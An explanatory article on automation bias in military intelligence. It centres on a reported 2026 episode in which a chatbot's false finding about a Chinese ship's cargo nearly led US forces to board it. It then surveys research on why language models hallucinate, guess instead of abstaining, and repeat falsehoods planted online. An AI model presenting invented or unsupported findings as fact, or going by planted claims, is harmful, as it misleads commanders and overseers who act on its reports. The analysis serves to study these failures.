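# Automation bias and AI-generated threat reports: how false intelligence reaches military alerts

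## How a threat report reaches commanders, and where AI enters

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It matters to military intelligence because armed forces now use AI to sort sensor data, write reports about it and flag activity that looks hostile. A false finding introduced early can pass through all of these steps before anyone checks its source. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays an account by CNN, reports that US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a flawed report that an analyst had prepared with AI.

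In *AI and expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin argues that intelligence is fundamentally a form of delegation. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missile sites in person, so an intelligence service photographs them from orbit, intercepts the enemy's communications, recruits people with access, and works out what it all means. The commander has usually seen none of this material, only a report or a mark on a screen.

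### From the sensor to the decision

Seven stages lie between the sensor and the commander's order: collection, raw reporting, analysis, the intelligence report, dissemination, the alert and the decision to act. Real cases skip stages or return to earlier ones.

Three kinds of AI system handle information on its way to commanders, and news stories tend to call all of them "AI". A detector classifies sensor data. For example, it draws a box round an object in a satellite image and labels it a truck or a launcher. Fusion software combines feeds from many sensors and databases on one screen. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, summarises and writes text.

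Collection covers signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions, such as radar), satellite and drone imagery, and open sources, meaning anything publicly available, from newspapers to shipping registers. It yields far more than people can look at. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to do an initial sort so that analysts could start with what mattered most. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* explains that Maven later gave rise to two separate products, and their shared name causes a good deal of confusion. NGA Maven is a detector for imagery and video, and belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite and map intelligence. Maven Smart System is fusion software.

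Collection produces raw reporting: unanalysed intercepts, images, documents or statements. An AI object detector may process an image before an analyst opens it. The box it draws around a vehicle is an inference, though on screen it looks like part of the image. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists finding objects faster and directing analysts to abnormal activity in near real time among the benefits of the agency's detector. An NGA official quoted in ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* says the aim is to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours. The same article notes that algorithms still interpret context less well than people do.

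Much less is public about the use of AI on intercepts. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, among the agencies changing how they work to adopt AI quickly. The CIA tested about 300 AI projects over a year, in areas including translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

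At the analysis stage, someone decides what the material means, including which ship this is, whether two intercepts concern the same cargo, and how sure anyone can be. Palantir's Maven Smart System draws on more than 150 sources for this work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, though the figure comes from Palantir's own demonstrations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. Maven also takes in intelligence reports, drone video and maps, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays Defense News. Any errors in a finished report therefore enter the system with it.

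An analyst can ask a language model a question about a set of documents and get an answer in prose. The CIA plans to build AI assistants into all of its analysis platforms to draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends. A model's answer may include a claim that none of the documents contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Broadcom executive Garrett Lee described a hypothetical model with access to maintenance, supply and deployment data. It could answer a question about which units will soon struggle, even though that assessment appeared in none of the files. Lee was concerned about secrecy. In a threat report, the problem is that a reader can't check such a claim against any single page.

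An intelligence report is a document in a standard format that passes information or an assessment to people who may act on it. Language models are well suited to filling in standard formats. Semafor reported in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) that the CIA had used AI to produce its first report without human involvement. Spot reports are a simpler kind of report, giving brief details of something that has just happened. According to MeriTalk's account of a talk by the leader of a military team, the team built a tool for the White House's World Cup task force that cut one spot-reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

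Software can also act alone in dissemination, the sending of the report to those who need it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as NGA's director, told a conference that some of the agency's products involve "no human hands". These products are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a matrix that distinguishes machine reading of the image from machine distribution of the result. Whitworth's reason for the label was that commanders and the president can ask more questions if they know what they are looking at. That seems right, but he also suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

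An alert is a notice that a matter cannot wait. A watch officer may send one after reading a report, or software may generate it. On the Maven Smart System display, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A commander then decides whether to board, strike, send a drone for a closer look or do nothing. Maven can also propose a weapon and a munition for each target. Software that analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides, is called a decision-support system. For example, a program might rank ten suspected launchers and leave the order to fire to a colonel.

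### Errors that people and machines make together

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output although other available evidence contradicts it. An officer makes this error if a detector marks a vessel as a missile boat and he orders an intercept while live drone video shows the crew hauling in nets. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. This happens if the detector fails to mark a real missile boat and the officer on watch, who is used to relying on the marks, does not look closely at it.

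People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment. An analyst who once saw a detector mistake a water tank for a radar may ignore the detector from then on, even if it finds more launchers than the analyst does. Telling analysts to trust the machine less is therefore poor advice by itself, because it prevents mistakes only when the machine is wrong.

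A language model can introduce errors of its own by hallucinating, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. For example, its summary of an intercept might name a missile battery that neither speaker mentioned. In a study of military decision-support systems, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that language models can also fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. An invented sentence is harder to check than a misplaced box on an image, because the reader has to find the original intercept, while the image is already in view.

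### The argument for speed

The first argument for adopting AI is the volume of data. UA.News reports that US officials put Maven's daily intake at about 6 million pages of text, and Whitworth has said that NGA holds more data than any other US intelligence agency. People can't read or watch all of it. AI detectors make mistakes, but without them, realistically, no one would open much of the imagery, and any threats in it would be missed.

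CSET notes that commanders want these systems because they must integrate a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matches the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Officials also say that US forces used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Some of these claims come from the vendor's own events, and all of them measure output rather than how many recommendations were right.

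Rivalry with other countries is pushing US intelligence and defense agencies to adopt AI quickly. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, calls AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The Pentagon's top AI officer has responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

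These arguments are most convincing for detectors, which process material that would otherwise go unseen. The arguments are weaker for language models that write reports. Analysts already did that job, and the time saved may be time they used to spend reading the sources. A faster draft also doesn't help much if the commander then has to stop and check whether it is true.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, favours speed (Department of War, 2026; the name is the Trump administration's for the Department of Defense). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "AI-first" force and seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is a portal meant to give three million military and civilian personnel, at all classification levels,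 access to leading commercial models. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute.

Hegseth writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," alignment being how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He orders the department to track how fast the projects deploy, how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions, and future funding is to depend mainly on the usage and mission figures. The closest thing to an accuracy test in the unclassified text is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which Hegseth presents as a guard against ideological tuning. A program manager whose budget rises with usage has a weak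 incentive to tell people when not to use the tool.

### GenAI.mil and the spread of Maven

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By September 2026 the Pentagon was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Use has grown very fast, but the published figures don't all measure the same thing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Later that month the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, counted just over 1.6 million people who had used the platform at any time in its first six months. Michael's figure is almost certainly a running total too, not a daily count. The newest figure, from Graham's report of 24 September, is more than 2 million users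 in a single week, over half of the 3.5 million workforce that Michael cited.

There is no public figure for how many GenAI.mil users write intelligence reports with it. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the platform for memos, slides and award packages, and that some doubted it could do much more. Gemini on the platform reportedly handled data up to "Impact Level 5", which is sensitive but unclassified, so users were not supposed to enter secret intercepts. In June, Stanley spoke of taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*.

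Maven Smart System has also spread. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of submitting them by hand.

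Oversight has grown more slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). It also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials at the CDAO, which the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Owen Daniels of CSET considers responsible AI the same thing as AI that works in operations, so he does not think it competes with speed. He expects the staff shortage to make it harder to teach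 service members what the systems cannot do and when they should not default to a machine's judgment.

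## The 2026 report on a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. The claim was false, and the analyst who wrote the report had got it from a chatbot.

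The public account comes only from CNN, whose reporters spoke to four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters where the original intelligence came from, responded to CNN's request for comment, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The Straits Times reports that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

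Many other outlets ran the story, but they took it from CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Four sources is a respectable number for an article about classified events, and officials have stayed silent rather than denying the account. Still, the public has only those four people's word for what happened, and some retellings claim more than the four told CNN.

### From the manifest to the finished report

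The episode began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. The public doesn't know whether this was a copy of the manifest, an intercepted conversation about it or a summary. An analyst at a special operations command then asked a chatbot about the material. Nobody has published the question or the answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the analyst simply asked what the cargo was or suggested that it might be for weapons.

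Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If that is right, which kind of system it was matters more for secrecy than for accuracy, because a government copy of a commercial model would make much the same mistakes.

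The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the tool was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The chatbot used secret material, and in June, after the episode, the Pentagon was still only discussing moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. That makes GenAI.mil somewhat less likely, and suggests either that the tool was a separate classified system or that an analyst broke the rules.

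According to Ynetnews, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and concluded that the ship was carrying the nuclear components. It is unknown which intercepts it used or what they contained. It is also unclear whether the chatbot searched the databases itself or the analyst supplied the documents.

It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. Most retellings of CNN's story say that it "incorrectly identified" the material on board, which could mean that it misread a real manifest entry or linked two accurate but unrelated records. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says that the chatbot "invented" the cargo details, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that it made up its conclusion. Both a misreading and an invention would count as hallucination, but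 an analyst would catch them differently. An analyst could catch an invented item by finding that the manifest has no such entry, but catching a misreading requires rereading the entry and understanding what the item is.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the intelligence report "entirely false", but outsiders cannot judge how bad the mistake was without knowing the cargo. Mistaking an industrial vacuum pump for part of a uranium enrichment plant would be an understandable error that a human analyst might also make, unlike mistaking a load of furniture for one.

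The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of CNN's account, describes it as the kind of document that military officials trust. TechRadar points out that there is no information on what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation.

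It is also unclear whether the report disclosed the use of AI. Officials learned that AI had been used only when they examined the report closely, just before the planned operation. The report therefore probably had no prominent label like NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT", though its readers may have missed one.

The analyst seems to have shown automation bias. Published information doesn't establish whether this was a commission error, which depends on what else the analyst could see, such as a manifest entry that plainly described something different. The officials who planned the boarding, by contrast, seem to have believed they were reading a colleague's work, so a warning to be careful with AI would not have helped them.

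### The planned boarding and the late check

The number and seniority of the people who received the intelligence report are not public. All four of CNN's sources said the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to a sentence from CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Schuler and Hindustan Times both report that two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Ynetnews attributes the boarding claim to all four, but the lower count is safer because it appears in several independent readings of CNN's text.

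Military aircraft were already in the air, according to the retellings, but these differ on how many people said so. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* attributes this claim to sources other than the two who described the boarding party, while other outlets don't separate the claims. The aircraft's type and mission are unknown. Sending a surveillance plane to watch the ship from a distance would be a much smaller step than sending helicopters carrying the boarding team.

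The accounts place the discovery "shortly before" the planned operation, which could mean minutes or most of a day. No account says whether anyone had given the final order to board.

Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence report and discovered that someone had used AI to help produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Perfil adds that they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the goods. That is plausible, but most other accounts mention only a closer look.

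None of the accounts identifies who made this check or explains what prompted it. This is the most important gap for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. If the check was routine before any boarding, the military has a safeguard that worked, though very late. But the outcome was mostly luck if one officer happened to find the claim odd.

The officials cancelled the operation before anyone boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive says the ship continued its commercial voyage. The ship's name, its destination and the exact date of the episode are not public.

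A single source told CNN that the intelligence community had seen other cases of AI hallucination since the tools began to spread through government. Retellings of CNN's report give no details of any other case.

Several veteran intelligence officials, some of whom broadly support the military's use of AI, told CNN that it has increased the pressure on analysts to produce and circulate intelligence quickly. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. Several sources also said that young analysts, who are used to the tools, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning. That is an impression rather than a measured finding, and veterans in most trades say something similar about newcomers. The complaint about speed is easier to believe because it matches what the Pentagon's leaders have asked for.

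CNN's sources also said that the military and the intelligence agencies are adopting AI without a single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Different organisations use different tools, with different instructions and safety standards. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's general principles require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability requirement, for example, does not specify what an analyst should check before sending out a finding about a ship's cargo.

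### Whether it "almost started a war"

Only one source is quoted as saying that the intelligence report "almost started a war", the phrase used in most of the headlines. In most versions of the story, the same source also called the report "entirely false", though TechRadar attributes the two remarks to different people. CNN itself made the more cautious claim that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked turning into an armed conflict.

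The claims grew stronger as other outlets repeated the story. The New Republic, citing CNN, wrote that the intelligence report "almost started World War III". TechRadar's headline used the phrase "nuclear arms on board", although the false finding concerned components for a weapons program.

Several things would have had to happen for the cancelled operation to lead to war. Someone would have had to order the boarding. Then either the boarding would have had to go badly, for example because the crew resisted and someone fired, or Beijing would have had to respond to a peaceful search with force. Both governments would then have had to keep escalating instead of settling the matter through diplomats.

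Perfil concludes that there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a clash would have followed. The accounts don't say whether Chinese warships were nearby, whether the White House had approved the boarding or whether Washington had contacted Beijing about the cargo. They call the ship Chinese without saying whether it was registered in China or only had a Chinese owner, which would affect how strongly Beijing could object.

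The Maritime Executive's assessment fits the known facts better than the headlines do. The Maritime Executive wrote that boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, and that in the wrong circumstances the mistake could have led to a broader conflict. Because officials caught the error in time, it called the actual result a misuse of resources.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the quotation, which is that US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report. The source's view still has some merit, because US forces were already fighting a war in the region and armed boardings can go wrong in unintended ways. The source may also know things that CNN did not publish.

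### The senators' letter and the official follow-up

Within days of CNN's story, three Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask for an investigation. The senators were Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, who leads the Democrats on the defence spending subcommittee. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), published on 22 September, quotes their letter at length. They asked both men to give inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, unrestricted access to examine the reported failures.

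The letter covers the ship incident and a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated map data. The senators asked investigators to determine whether there had been other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that had not become public, and wanted more public disclosure of the findings.

These senators sit on committees that oversee intelligence and defence, but their letter does not confirm CNN's story. They cite "a public report" about the ship and write of "potential AI-hallucination". IANS notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. Their caution isn't evidence against the story either, because they may know more from classified briefings but couldn't say so in a public letter.

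The letter also differs from CNN's account on who sent out the false intelligence. The senators say Special Operations Command Pacific disseminated it. In the accounts based on CNN's story, that command supplied the original information about the manifest, and it is less clear which headquarters sent out the finished report. An investigation would need to settle this early, because it determines whose review procedures failed.

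The senators accept that AI has a place in intelligence analysis but complain that the Pentagon has put fast adoption ahead of governance. They criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on the use of AI in national security. They also object to a defence strategy that they say treats governance requirements as obstacles, which is a fair description of Hegseth's January memo.

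The letter is less convincing on the remedy. It says that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No intelligence service has eliminated human errors from its reports, and one is unlikely to do better with a language model's errors. The request to look for undisclosed failures is more useful, since a single near miss doesn't show how often false findings get through.

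The law news service Law360 also covered the letter in Briseño (2026), *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. Since then, it appears that no inspector general has announced an inquiry into the ship episode and that no official reply to the senators has been published. An existing review might cover the episode. On 3 June, more than three months before CNN's story, the Department of War Inspector General (2026) announced coordinated oversight of Operation Epic Fury with the inspectors general of the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. The law requires this oversight, and the episode took place during the same war, but the announcement gives no sign that the inspectors general planned to examine intelligence reports written with AI.

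The episode came up in Congress again on 29 October, in a letter to President Trump from Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees. They wrote that the near miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They used the ship as an example in a letter mainly about Trump's own use of chatbots. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on matters such as record keeping, vendor contracts and security, and for information about past incidents involving chatbots.

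In October, the Government Accountability Office published the review that had found the Pentagon's responsible-AI division short of staff. For this general review, auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 projects to build AI weapons or tools. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Ten officials are too few to represent the department, but without such monitoring the Pentagon would struggle to answer the senators' question about other failures.

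## Why language models draw false findings from real records

An analyst can give a language model a genuine document and get back a false finding. Too little is public about the Chinese ship to show how this works, so an invented example is easier to follow. Suppose a cargo ship called the Jade Heron is sailing from China to a port in the Gulf with this manifest:

| Line | Goods | Quantity | Stated use |
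|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zirconium silicate | 20 tonnes | Glaze for ceramic tiles |
| 2 | Vacuum pumps | 6 | Food packaging |
| 3 | Aluminium tube | 40 bundles | (left blank) |

The cargo is innocent, and the tube is for irrigation. But nuclear reactors use zirconium metal to encase their fuel, and uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps and can use aluminium tube. The analyst asks a chatbot whether the ship is carrying anything of concern.

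### Likely text and rare facts

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a huge body of text. Developers then adjust the model, in post-training, to behave like a helpful assistant. Pretraining favours text that resembles the training data, whether or not it is true of a particular ship.

Suppose the analyst asks the model what the aluminium tube on line 3 is for. News stories about aluminium tube in the Middle East are probably more often about uranium enrichment than irrigation, because few journalists write about irrigation pipe. "Centrifuge parts" is therefore a likely answer, even though those words appear nowhere in the manifest.

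Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier job, which is sorting true statements from false ones. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can turn it into a sorter by accepting the statements above some cut-off. If it makes a poor sorter, it must also write false statements at some minimum rate:

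error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The sorting error is the share of statements the sorter gets wrong when half are true and half are random errors. The second term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, if a model missorts 10% of statements about who owns which ship, roughly 20% or more of the statements it writes about owners will be false.

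Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It is likely to get Einstein's right because that date appears in many places. The owner of a small cargo ship may appear on one page of one shipping register, so anything the chatbot adds from memory about the Jade Heron's owner is suspect.

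The proof covers only models straight out of pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The estimate based on rare facts concerns what a model recalls from training, so it does not predict how well the model reads a manifest the analyst pasted in.

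*Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, counts anything in the source documents as a fact. A chatbot that repeated a lie from the web would not be hallucinating by that definition, but the lie would do just as much harm in a threat report.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to leave line 3 blank, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing instead. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the chatbot has a 30% chance of guessing the tube's purpose correctly. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy, as it would be with any chance above zero. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine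 gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated level of confidence, t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. A mistake loses one point at t = 0.5, three at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as two), and nine at t = 0.9. With a three-point penalty, the 30% guess about the tube would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, on average, so the model would score higher by answering "I don't know."

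Kalai and colleagues support this argument about incentives with proofs rather than a training experiment. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which could change its training without waiting for the leaderboards. Still, models behave roughly as the argument predicts. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic and English models, examined questions that models failed to answer correctly. Most of the open models and two of the three frontier models it compared guessed on almost all of them. The Jais models mostly responded that they didn't know. The developers were testing their own product, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the result suggests that training can reduce guessing.

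Models that abstain more can hallucinate less, but they also leave more questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave accurate answers equally often, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with almost 59% for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini declined to answer about half of the questions, and an analyst with a deadline would probably stop using a chatbot that did that.

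### Wrong records and look-alikes

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Retrieval can find the wrong record, such as the Jade Heron's manifest from last year's voyage, when the ship carried different goods. It can also find only part of the right record, such as line 3 of the current manifest without the note on the next page that names the irrigation project.

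If the system retrieves the wrong manifest, the chatbot could summarise it perfectly and still give the analyst a false answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of answers with citations, treats retrieval errors as separate from hallucination. That is reasonable for research, but it means that a model's low hallucination rate does not guarantee that the system around it will find the right manifest.

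Models become less accurate as their input grows, so giving them every available document doesn't reliably prevent false findings. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested models on inputs of up to 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that length, the large model Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered about 82% of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document. On questions that required combining several documents, its accuracy fell from 93% with short inputs to 61%. Threat analysis often requires combining documents, such as matching a manifest to an intercept and a company record.

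Similar names cause a different kind of mistake. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked to identify a butterfly's genus from a photograph. The model placed the butterfly in the correct family from its hooked antennae but chose the wrong genus. It then described the butterfly as European, although the species lives in South and Central America.

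The same could happen with line 1 of the manifest. If the chatbot confuses zirconium silicate with zirconium metal, it may give a correct account of reactor fuel that has nothing to do with tile glaze. Or it might confuse the Jade Heron with the Jade Heron 2, a different ship that a navy once searched for weapons, and attach the wrong ship's record. The finding would then be false even though every sentence had a genuine source.

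### Inferences and leading questions

A chatbot can also read every line of a record correctly and still draw a conclusion the record doesn't support. Zirconium, vacuum pumps and aluminium tube all have some connection with the nuclear industry, so a model may write that the cargo is "consistent with" a weapons program. That is true, but the same goods are also used in tile-making, food packaging and irrigation.

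A conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a purchased tube is of a grade suitable for centrifuges, a 70% chance that the buyer is a front company and a 70% chance that the buyer works for a weapons program. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. Readers can miss this when a fluent paragraph presents each step as settled.

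*HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models on grid-based games, chess and computer terminals, where the researchers could define exactly what was true. The best models made almost no errors about what they had directly observed, but they still made errors about earlier observations and about what an action would cause. These settings are very different from shipping, but the result fits the manifest problem, where copying "zirconium silicate" correctly is easier than working out what a buyer could do with it.

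The wording of the question also affects the answer. If an analyst asks "Which of these goods could be for a nuclear weapons program?" instead of "What is this ship carrying?", the model is likely to list suspicious items rather than describe the cargo as a whole. The question is legitimate, and a human expert might name the same three items. But if the analyst copies the answer into a report without the question, readers may mistake a list of possibilities for a list of findings.

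There is less evidence on leading questions than on guessing. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested models on several tasks, including questions with contradictory premises, and ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second. Because the ranking combines these tasks, it doesn't show how much a bad premise alone misleads a model.

Fabricated evidence seems to have a strong effect on language models. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models on questions that nobody could know the answer to and found that fabricated evidence led them to commit to an answer anyway. The rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, and more capable models were not consistently better. Adding a single instruction largely corrected the problem, so an analyst who tells the chatbot that "the manifest does not establish this" is an acceptable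 answer may get a more honest reply.

Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models abstained more often on the invented ones and struggled more with the real ones. The researchers attribute this to the few traces that real but obscure things leave in the training text, which are enough to encourage a guess. The same would apply to most small cargo ships, which are also real but obscure.

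### Falsehoods planted in open sources

People deliberately plant some false claims on the web. Suppose someone posts a claim on a website that the Jade Heron delivered centrifuge parts last year. A chatbot that searches the web may combine this claim with the genuine manifest, and the claim then seems to explain the blank on line 3. *HalluWorld* found a related weakness in its simulated environments, where models consistently relied on testimony over direct observation.

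NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells data about false claims, regularly tests chatbots on falsehoods circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. One reason was that they had stopped refusing to answer. They declined 31% of questions in 2024 and none in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's text. Developers had also given them web access. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes improved some answers but spread more misinformation in others.

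Individual chatbots varied widely around the average. The Decoder reports that Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini about 17%. Perplexity, which searches the web for its answers, debunked every claim in 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

In 2025, NewsGuard published monthly audits of how often chatbots repeat false claims, including one by Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*. That year's false claims included one about a Chinese military plane in Iran, the kind of claim the Jade Heron's analyst might come across. Those results are now dated, and the latest overall figure appears to be from January 2026, when 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 services again in May but announced that audit without an overall rate.

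The fall from 35% to 28% may not be a real improvement, because the claims and the chatbots tested had changed. The January audit used only ten false claims, all on controversial subjects in the news. It tested how chatbots handle misinformation, so 28% is not an estimate of how many of their ordinary answers are false.

Foreign-language sources may carry more risk. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. These rates count refusals as well as false claims, so they aren't comparable with the 35%. They still matter to an analyst who uses a chatbot to read Chinese shipping news.

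### Measured error rates

Roig's test comes closest to the problem on line 3. He filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so he knew every correct answer and didn't need people or another AI model to grade the results. He included trap questions about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about a field that a particular document left blank.

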